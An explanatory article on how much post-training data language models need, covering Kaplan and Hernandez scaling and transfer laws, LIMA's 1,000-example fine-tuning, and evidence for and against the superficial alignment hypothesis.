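# How much fine-tuning data larger language models need, and the superficial alignment hypothesis

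## Pretraining, fine-tuning and three separate claims

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous amount of raw text. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the result into a model that answers questions, follows instructions or does a particular job. Post-training data can be expensive because people often have to write or grade it, so researchers have long asked how little is enough. Several experiments since 2021 suggest that larger models need less of it. A related view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model has very little left to learn after pretraining.

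### How a model gets from raw text to answers

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the network reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimiser then adjusts the network's parameters (its numerical weights, which can number from millions to over a trillion) to make the real next token slightly more probable. The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data, and corpora can therefore often reach trillions of tokens, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains.

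Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the internet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, both correctly gave George W. Bush. The base model then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar, while Tülu added only Bush's dates in office and stopped.

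The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. It keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on example prompts paired with the responses its developers want.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model discourages the language model from exploiting quirks in the scoring. Where answers are checkable, a program can replace the reward model by comparing a maths answer with the key or running tests on code. Lambert and others call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

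The amounts of data vary widely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose 2022 recipe became the standard one, started with roughly 10,000 supervised examples, by Lambert's account, followed by preference comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000. Tülu 3, in 2024, used about a million supervised examples and a million preference pairs, followed by only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Models and datasets both grew over those years, but this doesn't directly contradict the idea that bigger models need less data, because that idea concerns the data needed for a fixed result and developers wanted much more from the later models. Lambert also notes that reproducing an older recipe's results takes less data as time passes, though better data and methods could explain this just as well as better base models.

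Two methods of adapting a model with less compute come up repeatedly in this debate. The first, in-context learning, changes no parameters. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model follows their pattern while they remain there.

Adapters train a small number of parameters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that full fine-tuning takes 16 GB of graphics memory per billion parameters, or around 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. The most popular adapter method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a correction to them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. Its correction could be the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The 8 is the adapter's rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be.

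How much this restriction hurts performance depends on the task. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA's inventors matched full fine-tuning on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 while training 10,000 times fewer parameters. In later comparisons on Llama-2-7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning at both instruction following and continued pretraining on new text. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap only for instruction following. This hints that absorbing new material requires a bigger change to the network than learning to behave like an assistant.

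### Loss, power laws and running out of data

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its cross-entropy loss. At each position, take the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, take the natural logarithm, and flip the sign. The loss is the average over all positions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct token at four positions. The individual losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30 nats, and the average is 1.15 nats. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. A lower loss is better, but the loss on real text can't reach zero because people's next words aren't fully predictable.

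Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens and found that the loss followed power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. With plenty of data, the loss fell in proportion to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the model multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, so a loss of 3.00 becomes 2.85 after one doubling and 2.70 after two. Halving the loss by increasing model size alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

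That holds only while there is enough text. Kaplan and colleagues fitted one formula to both limits at once, with $D$ for the number of tokens in the dataset:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The first term inside the brackets shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. Whichever is larger sets the loss. Putting in their fitted constants ($\alpha_N = 0.076$, $\alpha_D = 0.103$, $N_c = 6.4 \times 10^{13}$, $D_c = 1.8 \times 10^{13}$) gives these values:

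| Parameters | Loss with 100 million tokens | Loss with 22 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.65 | 3.29 |
| 100 million | 3.51 | 2.77 |
| 1 billion | 3.48 | 2.37 |

In the right-hand column, each tenfold increase in size brings a large improvement, so those models are limited by their size. In the middle column, the last tenfold increase brings almost none. Those models are limited by their data, and the formula's floor for 100 million tokens is 3.48, which a network of any size would be unable to get below. Fine-tuning usually also combines a big model with a small dataset, but the model has already been pretrained. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) found in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* that pretrained models kept improving with size where models trained from scratch had stopped.

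The 2020 experiments also led to an early version of the idea that bigger models need less data. Larger models reached any given loss after fewer optimisation steps and fewer tokens, which Kaplan and colleagues called sample efficiency. A very large model needed almost 100 times fewer tokens than the smallest one.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying that number to fine-tuning. First, it counts tokens processed during training, not the size of the dataset a developer would have to collect. For dataset size, the formula above implies a much smaller saving, which levels off as models grow. Reaching a loss of 3.5 would take 209 million tokens at 10 million parameters, 104 million at 100 million parameters and 96 million at a billion, and a model of any size would need at least 94 million. Second, the models were all trained from scratch on web text, so the 2020 results don't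 show how a pretrained model behaves on a new task. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why the laws held and that the fit was poor for the smallest datasets.

A larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss under both Kaplan and colleagues' formula and the 2022 correction by Hoffmann and colleagues. The two teams disagreed about how to divide a computing budget. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra budget on larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow about equally, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier team's reliance on runs that had not finished converging.

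### Three claims that travel together

Discussions of fine-tuning data tend to conflate three claims. The first is that larger models need less fine-tuning data to reach the same result. The second is that a small, carefully chosen dataset can match a much larger one. The third is that post-training only selects among response styles the base model already has, and adds no capability.

The format claim makes the other two unsurprising. If fine-tuning only has to teach the model which of its existing ways of responding to use, a few examples should be enough. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derived the curation claim from the format claim this way, then showed that training on 1,000 examples could beat training on 52,000. But the success of small datasets doesn't prove the format claim, because they can work for other reasons.

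Suppose that writing a short working program takes ten component skills, such as putting steps in order, keeping track of named quantities and closing every open bracket. Two base models have read English prose but no code. The small one has learned five of the ten skills from recipes, logic puzzles and legal documents, and the large one has learned eight. If each missing skill takes 200 example programs to learn, the small model needs 1,000 programs and the large one needs 400, so the size claim is true. Now suppose the 400 programs were chosen so that each exercises a missing skill, while a scraped collection of 20,000 mostly repeats the same few loops. If the two sets teach the large model equally well, the curation claim is also true. But the format claim is false, because neither model could write a working program before fine-tuning and both can afterwards. The large model learned quickly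 because pretraining had supplied most of the skills, but fine-tuning still had to teach it the other two.

Post-training could also be purely a matter of format without larger models needing less fine-tuning data. For example, every base model, whatever its size, might need about 50 examples before it consistently answers questions.

A defender of the format claim can reply that the programming ability was latent all along, since the parts were there. The argument is then about what "capability" means, as is much of the published disagreement. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that the hypothesis came without definitions of "knowledge" or "capabilities". Its supporters have offered three different kinds of evidence for it: that a few examples suffice, that changing a few parameters suffices,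 and that a good prompt suffices with no training. Its critics have read it as predicting that performance should level off almost at once, and have judged it incomplete when performance kept improving with more data.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a more usable distinction, based on what a model can produce in practice within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. A practical limit is needed because a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so almost any answer is possible in principle. Elicitation makes behaviour already within the limit more reliable, while creation brings new behaviour within it. By that standard, the programming case is creation, provided that the base models really did fail over many attempts, and the change from Llama's rambling to Tülu's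 tidy answer about the president is elicitation. The boundary moves with the budget, which some readers will find unsatisfying. Under this definition, two popular shortcuts, looking at whether a developer used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and looking for a higher benchmark score, can't settle which of the two happened. A score can rise by the same amount whether a rare success becomes common or the model gains a new ability.

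### Who needs to know

The distinction between the three claims matters to anyone paying for data. Lambert recalls that many open research groups fell behind after ChatGPT because they could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. If the size claim holds for a task, such a group can start from a larger base model and buy less data. Hernandez and colleagues suggested measuring that trade-off before committing to either. If the curation claim holds, the group should spend its money on better examples. The format claim matters more to a buyer who wants the model to do something it currently can't than to one who wants a change of tone.

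If post-training adds no skills, forecasters can predict most of what future models will be able to do from pretraining runs. If it does add skills, they also have to track how much computing developers use for it, which has been changing quickly. DeepSeek's R1 made reinforcement learning with checkable answers famous. That training took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert reports that by 2026, a single experimental run in research on scaling up reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

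Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities before or after release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so a test of the model as released may understate what it could do after a little fine-tuning. The size claim, if true, means that this fine-tuning needs less data as models improve. Evaluators mostly don't need to settle whether an ability was latent or new, because they care about how much work it takes to get it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that adapting a pretrained model to a task often takes just a few kilobytes of information.

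## The transfer scaling law: pretraining as a multiple of fine-tuning data

Hernandez and colleagues measured the value of pretraining in terms of data. They took a pretrained model fine-tuned on a small dataset and asked how much more data an identical model without pretraining would need to reach the same loss. They called this extra amount the effective data transferred. It grew with model size regularly enough to fit a short formula, which was the first to quantify the claim that larger models need less fine-tuning data.

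### How the experiment worked

The target task was predicting Python code. Hernandez and colleagues collected about 22 billion characters of it from public GitHub repositories and held back a part for testing. They then trained Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, under three curricula:

- Python only, starting from random weights
- English text first, then Python
- an equal mix of English text and code in other programming languages first, then Python

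"Scaling Laws for Transfer" varied the amount of Python code from about 100,000 characters to billions, and model size up to around a billion parameters. It scored every model by its cross-entropy loss on held-out Python code.

To find the effective data transferred for one fine-tuned model, start with its test loss. Next, train models of the same size from scratch on larger and larger amounts of Python, and plot their loss against the amount of data. The curve falls, and at some point it passes through the fine-tuned model's loss. The amount of Python at that point is the total effective data, $D_E$. Subtract the Python that the fine-tuned model really used, $D_F$, and what remains is the effective data transferred:

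$$D_T = D_E - D_F$$

In the paper's labelled example, a 40-million-parameter model was pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. A model of the same size trained from scratch needed roughly 1,000 times as much Python, or 300 million characters, to match it.

English web text contains some Python, which could have inflated the apparent transfer from English. Before any fine-tuning, the larger text-pretrained models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text dataset. If the text had contained that much Python and nothing else was helping, mixing in another 0.3% should have doubled the effective amount of Python. When Hernandez and colleagues did this, the effective amount rose by a factor of 4.5, and they concluded that most of the benefit came from the English. The text could still have contained a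 smaller amount of Python. An amount equal to 0.09% of the text would fit the same results if each character were worth 3.5 characters in from-scratch training, but then English pretraining would still be multiplying the value of the Python, which is the effect in question.

### The formula

With $N$ for the number of parameters and both data quantities in characters, the fit is:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

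| Pretraining data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $1.9 \times 10^4$ | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | $2.1 \times 10^5$ | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The transfer scaling law held over about four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data. For the text-pretrained models, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the effective data transferred by $10^{0.38}$, or 2.4. A tenfold increase in fine-tuning data multiplies it by only $10^{0.18}$, or 1.5.

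Including other programming languages in pretraining makes $k$ eleven times larger but $\alpha$ smaller, so the advantage over pretraining on text alone shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows. The mixed pretraining transfers 4.2 times as much as text alone at 100,000 characters of Python, and 2.4 times as much at 100 million.

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the exponents had a meaning beyond this experiment, with $\alpha$ measuring how close the pretraining data is to the target (smaller values for closer data) and $\beta$ measuring how generally the model learns. Two pretraining mixtures and one target language are limited evidence for this interpretation. The shared value of $\beta$ also comes partly from the fitting method. They first fitted each fine-tuning dataset size separately, noticed that the slopes were all close to 0.38, and then used that one value in the overall fit.

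### Why the multiplier shrinks

The data multiplier is the total effective data divided by the fine-tuning data actually used. Substituting the formula for $D_T$ gives:

$$\frac{D_E}{D_F} = 1 + \frac{D_T}{D_F} = 1 + \frac{k\,N^{\beta}}{(D_F)^{1-\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.18$, the power of $D_F$ in the denominator is 0.82. Ten times more fine-tuning data therefore divides the last term by 6.6, because the denominator of $D_T/D_F$ grows tenfold and the numerator only 1.5-fold. These are the multipliers that the text coefficients imply:

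| Fine-tuning data (characters) | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,660 | 3,970 |
| 1 million | 251 | 602 |
| 10 million | 39 | 92 |
| 100 million | 6.7 | 15 |

Total effective data still rises as the multiplier falls, from 166 million characters to 674 million in the middle column. But the multiplier is an average, so it overstates what additional data adds. For the smaller model, the first 100,000 characters are worth an average of 1,660 characters each, while one more adds about 300. At 100 million characters, one more adds about two.

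For the paper's labelled example, the formula gives a multiplier near 475, less than half the 1,000 or so in the figure. The second row of coefficients doesn't explain the gap, since it would give about 1,800. The formula summarises many runs and can evidently be off by a factor of two for a single run. This may be partly because Hernandez and colleagues fitted the fraction of effective data that came from pretraining, which is 99.8% for a multiplier of 475 and 99.9% for a multiplier of 1,000. Small errors in the measured loss could easily produce that difference.

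### Trading model size for data

The formula also gives an exchange rate between parameters and fine-tuning data. Take two models with sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$ and ask when they have the same effective data transferred:

$$k\,D_1^{\alpha} N_1^{\beta} = k\,D_2^{\alpha} N_2^{\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{D_1}{D_2} = \left(\frac{N_2}{N_1}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}$$

For text pretraining, $\beta/\alpha$ is 2.11, so a model ten times larger needs $10^{2.11}$, or about 130, times less fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues rounded the ratio to 2 and reported a factor of about 100.

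For a 100-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 100 million characters, the formula gives 574 million characters of effective data transferred. A billion-parameter model reaches the same figure with about 774,000 characters of fine-tuning data. Both cases are inside the range of the fit but near its upper limits, which are about 100 million characters of fine-tuning data and about a billion parameters.

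However, holding $D_T$ fixed leaves out the fine-tuning data itself, which also counts towards the total. The smaller model has 574 million characters from pretraining plus 100 million from fine-tuning, or 674 million in total. The larger model has the same 574 million plus less than one million, so it would need about 1.9 million characters of fine-tuning data to match that total. The saving is then 54-fold instead of 130-fold. With smaller datasets the correction is negligible, because nearly all the effective data comes from pretraining.

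The exchange rate is high in large part because extra fine-tuning data adds so little. Making the model ten times larger raises the effective data transferred by a factor of only 2.4, but getting the same increase from fine-tuning data takes 130 times as much of it, so the exchange rate is 130. With mixed pretraining, $\beta$ is the same, so size helps exactly as much as before, but $\alpha$ is about half as large, and the exchange rate rises to about 9,100. The rate is 70 times higher because extra Python is less valuable when pretraining has already covered more of what it could teach. In the example above, that rate would leave the billion-parameter model with 11,000 characters of Python, well below any amount used in the experiment.

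Because $\alpha$ is small, the rate is also sensitive to small changes in it. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.18 to 0.15 would raise the rate to about 340, and raising $\alpha$ to 0.25 would lower the rate to 33. Misses like the one in the labelled example matter for the same reason, since making up a factor of two in $D_T$ with fine-tuning data alone takes 47 times as much data. Such errors cancel out of the exchange rate only if they affect all model sizes equally. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than the figure of 130.

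### When equal effective data means equal loss

Developers care about loss, and two models with the same effective data don't always have the same loss. Their losses match only if models of both sizes, trained from scratch on that much data, would reach the same loss. This is roughly true when data is the bottleneck.

The 2020 scaling laws for English text allow a rough check. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model with $N$ parameters needs at least $5 \times 10^3 \cdot N^{0.74}$ tokens to avoid noticeable overfitting, which is 4.2 billion tokens for 100 million parameters and 23 billion for a billion parameters. At four characters per token, the 574 million characters in the example are only about 140 million tokens, so both models are well inside the data-limited range. The same paper's loss formula gives them nearly equal losses, 3.41 for the smaller model and 3.37 for the larger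 one. A model with a million parameters would have a loss of 4.00 on the same data, because its size limits it. The English coefficients won't carry over exactly to Python, but the pattern should.

Outside that range, the larger model would have a clearly lower loss with the same effective data, so it could match the smaller model with less data. But the formula for $D_T$ no longer fits there.

### Large datasets and ossification

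Hernandez and colleagues restricted their formula to the low-data regime, which covers fine-tuning sets of up to 10% of $D(N)$. They estimated $D(N)$ for each model size as the amount of Python that would bring a model trained from scratch within 1% of its best possible loss. Above the 10% limit, the fit broke down for models pretrained on the text and code mixture and worsened more slowly for models pretrained only on text. One explanation they offered is that loss curves for large datasets nearly overlap, so a tiny change in loss produces a huge change in the estimated effective data. They also thought that training settings matter more when data is plentiful, and they had done little tuning.

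Pretraining hurt small models when the fine-tuning dataset was very large. The pretrained models failed to match models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times $D(N)$ of Python. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, meaning that the weights settle during pretraining and can no longer absorb new information well. They compared training from scratch to learning a sport young, before bad habits form.

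Larger models have mostly fared better. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 GB of Python to make Codex, an early programming model. To their surprise, starting from a pretrained model didn't improve the final result, although training converged faster. The transfer formula predicts about the same outcome, though the dataset is far too large for the formula. At 12 billion parameters and 159 billion characters, it gives 13 billion characters of effective data transferred, an addition of only 8%.

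*Code Llama* (2023) describes a more favourable case. Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 500 billion tokens, mostly code, and gave a pretrained Llama 2 model the same training. The pretrained model reached the from-scratch model's final loss about halfway through, with 240 billion fewer tokens. The comparison showed no sign of ossification, although Llama 2 had already seen some code in pretraining, so this was a smaller change in data than from English to Python.

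Training from scratch can overtake fine-tuning even in recent models, given enough data. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained 2-billion-parameter models on single languages. Models that started from a multilingual checkpoint did better at first, but models trained from scratch passed them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The compute needed to reach this crossover grew with model size as $N^{1.65}$. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the number of tokens needed grows as $N^{0.65}$, or by 57% for every doubling of the model. This agrees with the 2021 observation that small models have this problem first, but Longpre and colleagues did not explain the crossover, so ossification is only one possible cause.

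Very long pretraining can cause a different problem. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They found no such drop in a 7-billion-parameter model at up to 3 trillion tokens. In their account, longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive, rather than too rigid to change, so fine-tuning damages more of what the model learned in pretraining.

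### Extrapolating to GPT-3

Hernandez and colleagues also applied the formula far outside its range. They wondered whether transfer could explain why GPT-3 did better with a few examples in its prompt than with none, so they entered GPT-3's size and set the fine-tuning data to a single character to represent having no examples.

By their calculation, text pretraining alone would be worth 370 million characters of Python. Raising the fine-tuning data from one character to 300, about the length of a few short examples, multiplied this by 2.8. Given this calculation, they found it unsurprising that GPT-3 had scored 10 to 15 points higher with a few examples than with none on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. For the text and code mixture, the starting value was 4.1 billion characters, and the 300 characters multiplied it by 1.7. Adding code helped less than they had expected.

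They rightly called the analysis speculative. It extends the fit upwards by two orders of magnitude in model size and downwards by five in data, and it treats in-context learning as equivalent to fine-tuning on the same text. Using one character to represent "no examples" is also awkward. With zero characters, the formula gives zero transfer for a model of any size, but the pretrained models in their own experiment clearly did better than that.

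### The missing loss equation

The formula predicts effective data, but it can't convert that into a loss. Hernandez and colleagues had hoped to predict a fine-tuned model's loss by fitting a formula $L(N, D)$ to the from-scratch Python models and then substituting $D_F + D_T$ for $D$. But the equation that Kaplan and colleagues had used for English fitted the Python runs too poorly for this, so they had to estimate every value of $D_T$ by interpolating between from-scratch runs. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) instead models the loss directly from the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data.

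Hernandez and colleagues thought that more careful tuning of the from-scratch runs might have produced a good fit. Later work suggests that tuning affects more than the quality of the fit. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million parameters. They fixed this by using up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and discourages memorisation. The loss then kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that strong weight decay cut their measure of overfitting by about 70%.

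This matters because $D_T$ is always measured relative to a from-scratch model. If that model is badly tuned, it needs more data to reach a given loss, and pretraining looks more valuable than it is. Larger models overfit small datasets more, so the distortion could grow with model size and inflate $\beta$, and with it the exchange rate. But better settings can help pretrained models too. When Kim and colleagues continued pretraining a model on mathematical text, an ensemble (several separately trained models with their predictions averaged) did better with 4 billion tokens than the default method did with 73 billion. These results don't show how much of the 2021 exchange rate would remain if the from-scratch and pretrained models were tuned equally well.

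With the experiment's smallest datasets, much of the learning happened during warm-up, when the size of the training steps gradually increases, so the schedule may have affected the results. All the models were Transformers trained on next-token prediction, and Python was the only target. Hernandez and colleagues left supervised tasks and reinforcement learning to future work, so their formula isn't direct evidence about teaching a model to follow instructions. The coefficients also aren't universal. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fits the same equation to models of heart recordings, and the exponent on model size is negative for all six tasks.

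### Testing whether more data is worth buying

Hernandez and colleagues proposed a cheap experiment to help developers decide whether to collect more fine-tuning data. Their example of data that is expensive to collect was human preferences about summaries. The developer fine-tunes the model on 1% and then 10% of the existing data, fine-tunes smaller models on the whole dataset, and works out how large a cut in model size hurts performance as much as the cut in data. This doesn't require the 2021 coefficients.

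For example, suppose that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10% of a company's data has the same loss as a 4-billion-parameter model trained on all of it. Over that range, ten times more data lowers the loss as much as doubling the model's size. If the trend continues, the company can compare the price of collecting ten times more data with the price of running a 16-billion-parameter model. With the coefficients for transfer from text to Python, ten times more data would instead be equivalent to about three times as many parameters.

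## The superficial alignment hypothesis: post-training as a choice of format

The superficial alignment hypothesis is about the training that turns a base model into an assistant, whereas the transfer law is about predicting code. Zhou and colleagues, who called this training alignment, proposed in 2023 that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Web text includes encyclopedia entries, arguments, exam papers and patient answers to strangers' questions. If the hypothesis is right, post-training mostly gets the model to write in the style of those patient answers.

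They inferred from this that a "rather small set of examples" should be enough to "sufficiently tune" a pretrained model.

### LIMA and its thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested the corollary on LLaMa 65B, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment". The training set contained about 750,000 tokens, nearly half of them from the how-to site wikiHow.

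| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit stories written to a prompt | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an existing dataset | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

They wanted varied prompts but responses in one consistent style, that of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, they took highly rated questions and the top answer to each. They dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, as well as those that used the first person or referred to other answers. They picked the Reddit material by hand, because jokes often win the most votes there. In the responses they wrote themselves, they usually acknowledged the question before answering it.

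Loss, the basis of the transfer law, was a poor guide to the quality of LIMA's responses. As training continued, the model's loss on held-out Stack Exchange examples rose, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but its responses improved. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose when to stop training by looking at responses to 50 prompts they had set aside.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA with five other models on 300 prompts. One of them, Alpaca 65B, was the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, with responses from an OpenAI model. The other four were commercial systems as of April 2023: OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

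| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Zhou and colleagues reported that LIMA tied with or beat GPT-4 in 43% of cases. Excluding ties, the workers chose GPT-4 about three times as often as LIMA. LIMA's wins over Alpaca and DaVinci003 are better evidence for the corollary, since OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

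Alpaca's dataset has 52,000 examples to LIMA's 1,000, but only about five times as much response text, because its responses are much shorter. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 51 tokens per response in Alpaca's dataset and 531 in LIMA's.

The dialogue test is stronger evidence for the hypothesis. LIMA was fine-tuned only on single prompts with single responses, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten live conversations. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues, ten of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and fine-tuned the base model again. Failures fell to 1 in 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model to hold a conversation, so the base model must already have had most of that ability. However, the test was small, and the researchers graded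 the responses themselves.

### What the votes and grades measured

To test the effects of data quality and quantity, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT grade its responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Two thousand varied Stack Exchange examples worked better than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised the grade by 0.5, but using up to 16 times as much filtered data did not improve it. They also noted that this smaller model trained more stably with at least 2,000 examples than with 1,000. This fits the claim that small models need more data, but they mentioned it only in passing.

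The grading instructions make the plateau less surprising. They don't mention accuracy, and the top grade goes to responses that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Once a model had learned the format, it could gain little by getting more answers right. Raghavendra and colleagues later scored answers for correctness and found that performance kept improving with more data.

The human votes have a similar weakness. In *MetaAI: Less is Less for Alignment*, an early forum critic objected that the LIMA study included no benchmark tests and noted that the corollary leaves "sufficiently" undefined. For example, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, which might be sufficient for a research demonstration but not for a public product.

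*Long Is More for Alignment* reports some of the missing benchmark results, for the smaller Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples left the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, almost unchanged (46.7%, against 46.6% for the base model), as the hypothesis predicts. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 39.0% to 48.5%. This also fits the hypothesis if the base model already had the correct information but was imitating people who didn't. Zhao and colleagues left out a test of grade-school maths because every model did so badly on it, so their results can't show whether a thousand examples are enough for reasoning.

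Their main experiment challenged careful curation by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca's dataset, regardless of quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat one trained on all 52,000 examples by 72% to 15%, and one trained on LIMA's examples by 46% to 28%. But on the larger Llama-2-13B, the model trained on LIMA's examples won by 44% to 36%.

An AI judge may favour longer responses. Zhao and colleagues checked this by making the models trained on Alpaca data write responses of similar length, and their own model still won. People told to ignore length also chose it over the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 comparisons. Because the small dataset was a subset of the large one, the result is strong evidence that a small dataset can beat a large one. But it undermines the idea that someone has to select the examples with great care, since GPT-3.5 gave most of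 the longest examples only 3.5 out of 5 for quality.

Zhao and colleagues also showed how much style affects the judges' preferences. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the 1,000 long responses with better structure and more detail, then trained on the new versions. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a preference test with an AI judge, nearly doubled from 3.2% to 6.0%, while its MMLU score rose by about one point.

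### Counting the tokens that change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence of what post-training teaches by comparing base models with their post-trained versions token by token. Their test has three steps:

1. Give a question to the post-trained model and let it write a full response, always taking its most probable token.
2. At each position, give the base model the question and everything the post-trained model has written so far.
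3. Find where the post-trained model's next token comes in the base model's ranking.

Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the fine-tuned model's token is also the base model's first choice, marginal if it is the second or third choice, and shifted if it ranks lower. On 1,000 questions to Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% of tokens were in the base model's top three. Across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, they reported that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted.

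Most shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" or the "1" that begins a list, and many others were part of refusals and safety warnings. Words with factual content were mostly unshifted. The differences were largest at the start of a response. In one example, the base model could name the right dog breed once it was given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge comes from pretraining and that a suitable opening is enough to bring it out.

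But at each position, the base model continued text from the post-trained model, so it had the benefit of every good choice up to that point. Even then, its top-ranked token differed from the post-trained model's at 22.3% of positions. If the base model had written the response itself, it would have diverged at the first of these positions, and everything after that could have been different.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which moves to change, and to what, could be very complicated.

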